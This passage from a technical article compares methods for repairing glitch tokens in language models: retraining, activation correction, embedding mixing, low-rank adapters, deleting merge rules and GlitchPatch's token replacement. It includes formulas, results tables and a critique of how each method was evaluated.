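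The added code is real text that uses the missing tokens, but the digit replacement is more artificial. It gives the tokens training examples while also teaching the model that people write native digits where they actually wrote ordinary ones. Shravan's evidence is a count of how often the tokens occur, which doesn't show how well the model learned them.

The audit may matter less for LightningLM's input embeddings than for most models'. LightningLM calculates each input vector from the token's bytes, using weights that all tokens share, so training partly shapes even an unused token's vector. Models with a separate row for each token lack this protection.

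A count of zero is conclusive only if the count covers all the training data. Shravan's earlier paper on the tokenizer, *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026), reports that 569 of its new merges, or 26.4%, never occurred in a sample of about a billion tokens. The paper does not establish whether these entries are useless or just rare. LightningLM's planned training data was about a thousand times larger than that sample.

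### Repairs inside a finished model

Trying to repair a finished model by training it on the tokens it rarely saw can badly damage its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 3,000 exercises in repeating tokens. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The share of a set of programming problems that it solved on its first attempt fell from 12.9% to 0.9%. Similar training by Fan and colleagues did less harm, lowering the MMLU score from 46.4% to 42.3%. Both used one narrow task, and a broader mixture of text might be safer.

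Three other methods intervene more selectively. GlitchProber, from Zhang and colleagues, corrects activations while the model runs. It uses a sample of normal tokens to find two groups of neurons in the late layers: those with an activation above 1 for over 99% of the tokens, and those whose activation never exceeds 1. When the model processes a glitch token, GlitchProber adds a number to the activations of the first group and divides those of the second by another number. It derives both numbers from the average difference between glitch and normal tokens.

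This correction is the same for every glitch token, so it contains no information about which token the model has read. It can work only if the later layers still have that information from elsewhere. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, GlitchProber repaired 50% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 37% when they used the same two numbers for every model. It also lowered Llama 2's MMLU score from 45.3% to 41.7%.

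GlitchEdit, from Tang and colleagues, changes a glitch token's embedding without any training. It mixes the token's vector with those of one to ten nearby normal tokens, trying different weights in steps of 0.1, and keeps the original vector if no mixture passes its tests. Mixing moves the vector towards a region that the later layers learned to process, but it also makes the token more like its neighbours, which have different meanings.

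GlitchCleaner, from Fan and colleagues, adds a small trained component called a low-rank adapter to the MLPs in late layers. For a weight matrix $W$, the model uses

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices, $r$ is their shared inner dimension and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. With $r = 4$, a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 needs about 60,000 new numbers, compared with 45 million in $W$. The gate $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the model behaves exactly as before on all other prompts. When the gate opens, however, the adapter affects the whole prompt and the reply.

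Fan and colleagues report an average repair rate of 87% on five models, ranging from 69% for Gemma 2B to 95% for Mistral 7B. But they seem to have trained and tested the adapter on the same tokens with the same prompt, so the adapter may have partly memorized the answers.

### Why deleting a merge rule fails

All three of these methods need access to the model's internals. Companies often prefer not to change a model they have already tested and deployed, so Tang and colleagues looked for a repair outside the model. They first tried deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the tokenizer would leave the string as two shorter tokens.

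On Qwen3.8 27B, this caused a new problem with the glitch token "rastructure". The tokenizer uses "rastructure" as an intermediate step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule, it splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on a word it used to handle correctly.

This happened so often that the repair made both models worse overall. The token counts below are calculated from the percentages Tang and colleagues report.

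| Model | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken | Glitch rate before | Glitch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,110 (36.8%) | 10,336 (9.7%) | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 11,995 (40.7%) | 14,183 (6.5%) | 11.9% | 12.7% |

Splitting the strings further, by also deleting the rules for their parts, broke still more normal tokens and didn't reliably repair more glitch tokens. A second round of deletions raised the repair rate to 44.2% on Qwen but lowered it to 33.1% on Llama.

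Picky BPE avoids this problem because it keeps the merge and removes only the leftover tokens. But this has to happen before model training, since it changes which strings have vocabulary entries.

### Replacing the token after tokenization

After tokenization, GlitchPatch replaces any glitch token in the result with other tokens that spell the same text. "Infrastructure" is already a single token by then, so replacing "rastructure" elsewhere doesn't affect it.

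Choosing the replacement is the difficult part. Splitting each glitch token into the two parts that BPE merged to create it repaired 38–44% of them on three models. GlitchPatch instead searches all combinations of normal tokens that could spell the string. It treats the positions between bytes as points and normal tokens as links between them, so every route from the start of the string to its end is a possible replacement. For example, "rastructure" might become "ra" and "structure", or "rast" and "ructure", if all of these are normal tokens.

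GlitchPatch ranks the routes by how often the model fails on each piece and each adjacent pair in a few short tests. It keeps the best eight and discards any that fail a basic test of repeating, spelling or counting. It then tries the rest on twelve further prompts, four for each skill, and calculates the utility of replacing glitch token $g$ with sequence $p$:

$$U(g,p) = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{m} - \kappa\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - \lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{B}$$

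Here $m$ is the number of prompts and $m_+$ is how many the model passed with the original token. $N_{\text{fix}}$ counts the failures the replacement repairs, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ counts the passes it turns into failures. The last term is a small penalty for length, where $\Delta$ is the number of added tokens and $B$ is the maximum GlitchPatch allows. The usual settings are $\kappa = 2$, $\lambda = 0.02$ and $B = 8$.

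Suppose the model passes 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token. One replacement has two tokens, repairs seven failures and breaks one pass. Its utility is

$$\frac{7}{12} - 2\times\frac{1}{4} - 0.02\times\frac{1}{8} \approx 0.08$$

Another has three tokens, repairs six failures and breaks nothing:

$$\frac{6}{12} - 0 - 0.02\times\frac{2}{8} \approx 0.50$$

GlitchPatch chooses the second, even though it repairs fewer failures. In this example, breaking one pass lowers the utility as much as six repairs raise it. The utility must also exceed 0.05, and the replacement must pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token.

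The formula has no value when $m_+$ is zero, so GlitchPatch leaves alone the few tokens for which the model fails all twelve prompts.

A more common obstacle is that a glitch token has few or no possible replacements. Of Qwen3.8's 29,451 glitch tokens, 1,473 (5%) have none, because they are single bytes or other short units that no sequence of normal tokens can spell. For another 5.6%, GlitchPatch found sequences, but none was useful enough. The repair rate rises with the number of possible sequences, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three sequences to 98.7% for tokens with more than 50.

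GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens on any of the ten models tested. Its table of replacements has no entries for normal tokens, so a prompt that contains only normal tokens reaches the model unchanged. If a prompt also contains a glitch token, replacing that token could affect the surrounding words, although Tang and colleagues found almost no such effect.

The replacement table works only for one tokenizer and one checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights). If developers fine-tune the model, they have to rebuild the table, which took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 GPUs.

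### How well models read unusual tokenizations

GlitchPatch depends on models understanding token sequences that they rarely or never saw in training. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 20 benchmarks in *Broken Tokens?*, splitting each entire prompt either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
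|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

GlitchPatch replaces only an occasional token, so it should cause much less disruption. Finer splits generally did more harm, which helps explain why GlitchPatch has to search for good replacements. When Tang and colleagues split every glitch token into characters or bytes, with no limit on length, they repaired only about half.

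Models develop this tolerance when developers train them to follow instructions. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, produced garbled replies to prompts split into characters, with phrases such as "haviin gauests at your hoome". Zheng and colleagues suggest that models read the unusual tokens as misspellings, and that a base model imitates them while an instruction-following model answers the prompt. Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch on models in their chat format, so it may work less well on base models.

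Splitting words into smaller pieces can help even with normal words. Llama 3.1 8B correctly counted the occurrences of a letter in a word 73.5% of the time when it received single characters, compared with 66.5% when it received the usual tokens. Some of GlitchPatch's success in spelling and counting may therefore come from the smaller pieces rather than from avoiding an abnormal vector. The smaller pieces cannot explain most of its success, because GlitchPatch also repaired 82% of the tokens that the models had failed to repeat.

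### Comparing the four repairs

Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on ten models with about 1.6 million normal tokens in total. Repair rates, build times and delays are averages.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Normal tokens broken | Build time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.6% | 382 | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.4% | 182 | 4.3 hours | None |
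| GlitchCleaner | MLP weights, through an adapter | 70.7% | 713 | 10.4 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.1% | 0 | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

These figures come from GlitchPatch's own developers, two of whom also led the work on GlitchEdit. The rival methods did better when their own developers tested them. GlitchProber's repair rate was about twice as high in its developers' tests, though those used older models. Both groups that tested GlitchCleaner used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but Fan and colleagues reported a repair rate of 95%, while Tang and colleagues reported 68%. If Fan and colleagues did reuse their training prompt, the lower figure is probably a better guide to how well the repair works with new prompts.

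The 713 normal tokens that GlitchCleaner broke are harder to explain. GlitchCleaner's gate should stay closed when a prompt contains no glitch token, leaving the model's answers unchanged. Either the test prompts contained glitch tokens or Tang and colleagues' version of the gate worked differently.

The two groups also disagree about speed. Fan and colleagues measured 66 tokens per second for the original Llama 2, 63 with GlitchCleaner and only 12 with a simple version of GlitchProber. The drop to 12 is far more than a 9% delay, so GlitchProber's speed must depend heavily on the quality of its implementation.

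The methods rank in the same order on tasks that none of them used for tuning. On Tang and colleagues' question, copying and code tasks, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 46.8% with GlitchProber, 51.9% with GlitchEdit, 57.9% with GlitchCleaner and 67.8% with GlitchPatch. This supports GlitchPatch's lead, although a group independent of Tang and colleagues would have more reason to tune the rival methods well.

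### Repairs do not correct token lists

GlitchPatch changes only the input and leaves the unembedding matrix the same, so it cannot correct a vocabulary projection. An under-trained token with a long output vector ranks just as high in a feature's list as before. The same is true of GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner, which change activations and MLP weights. Researchers still have to mask such tokens or adjust the scores, even for a model with one of these repairs.

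GlitchEdit's change to a token's input embedding also changes its output vector if the model ties the two, but leaves the output projection unchanged if the matrices are separate. Suppose that, in a tied model, a feature gives an under-trained token a score of 0.36 and one of its neighbours a score of 0.10. An equal mixture of the two vectors would score 0.23, so the token would rank lower, but its new position would partly reflect the neighbour's meaning.

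Editing a tied vector also affects how likely the model is to write the token. If GlitchEdit gave all the weight to the neighbours, the new vector would be an average of other tokens' vectors. By Demeter and colleagues' proof, the model could then never make the token its single most likely prediction, even if the edit helped the model read it.
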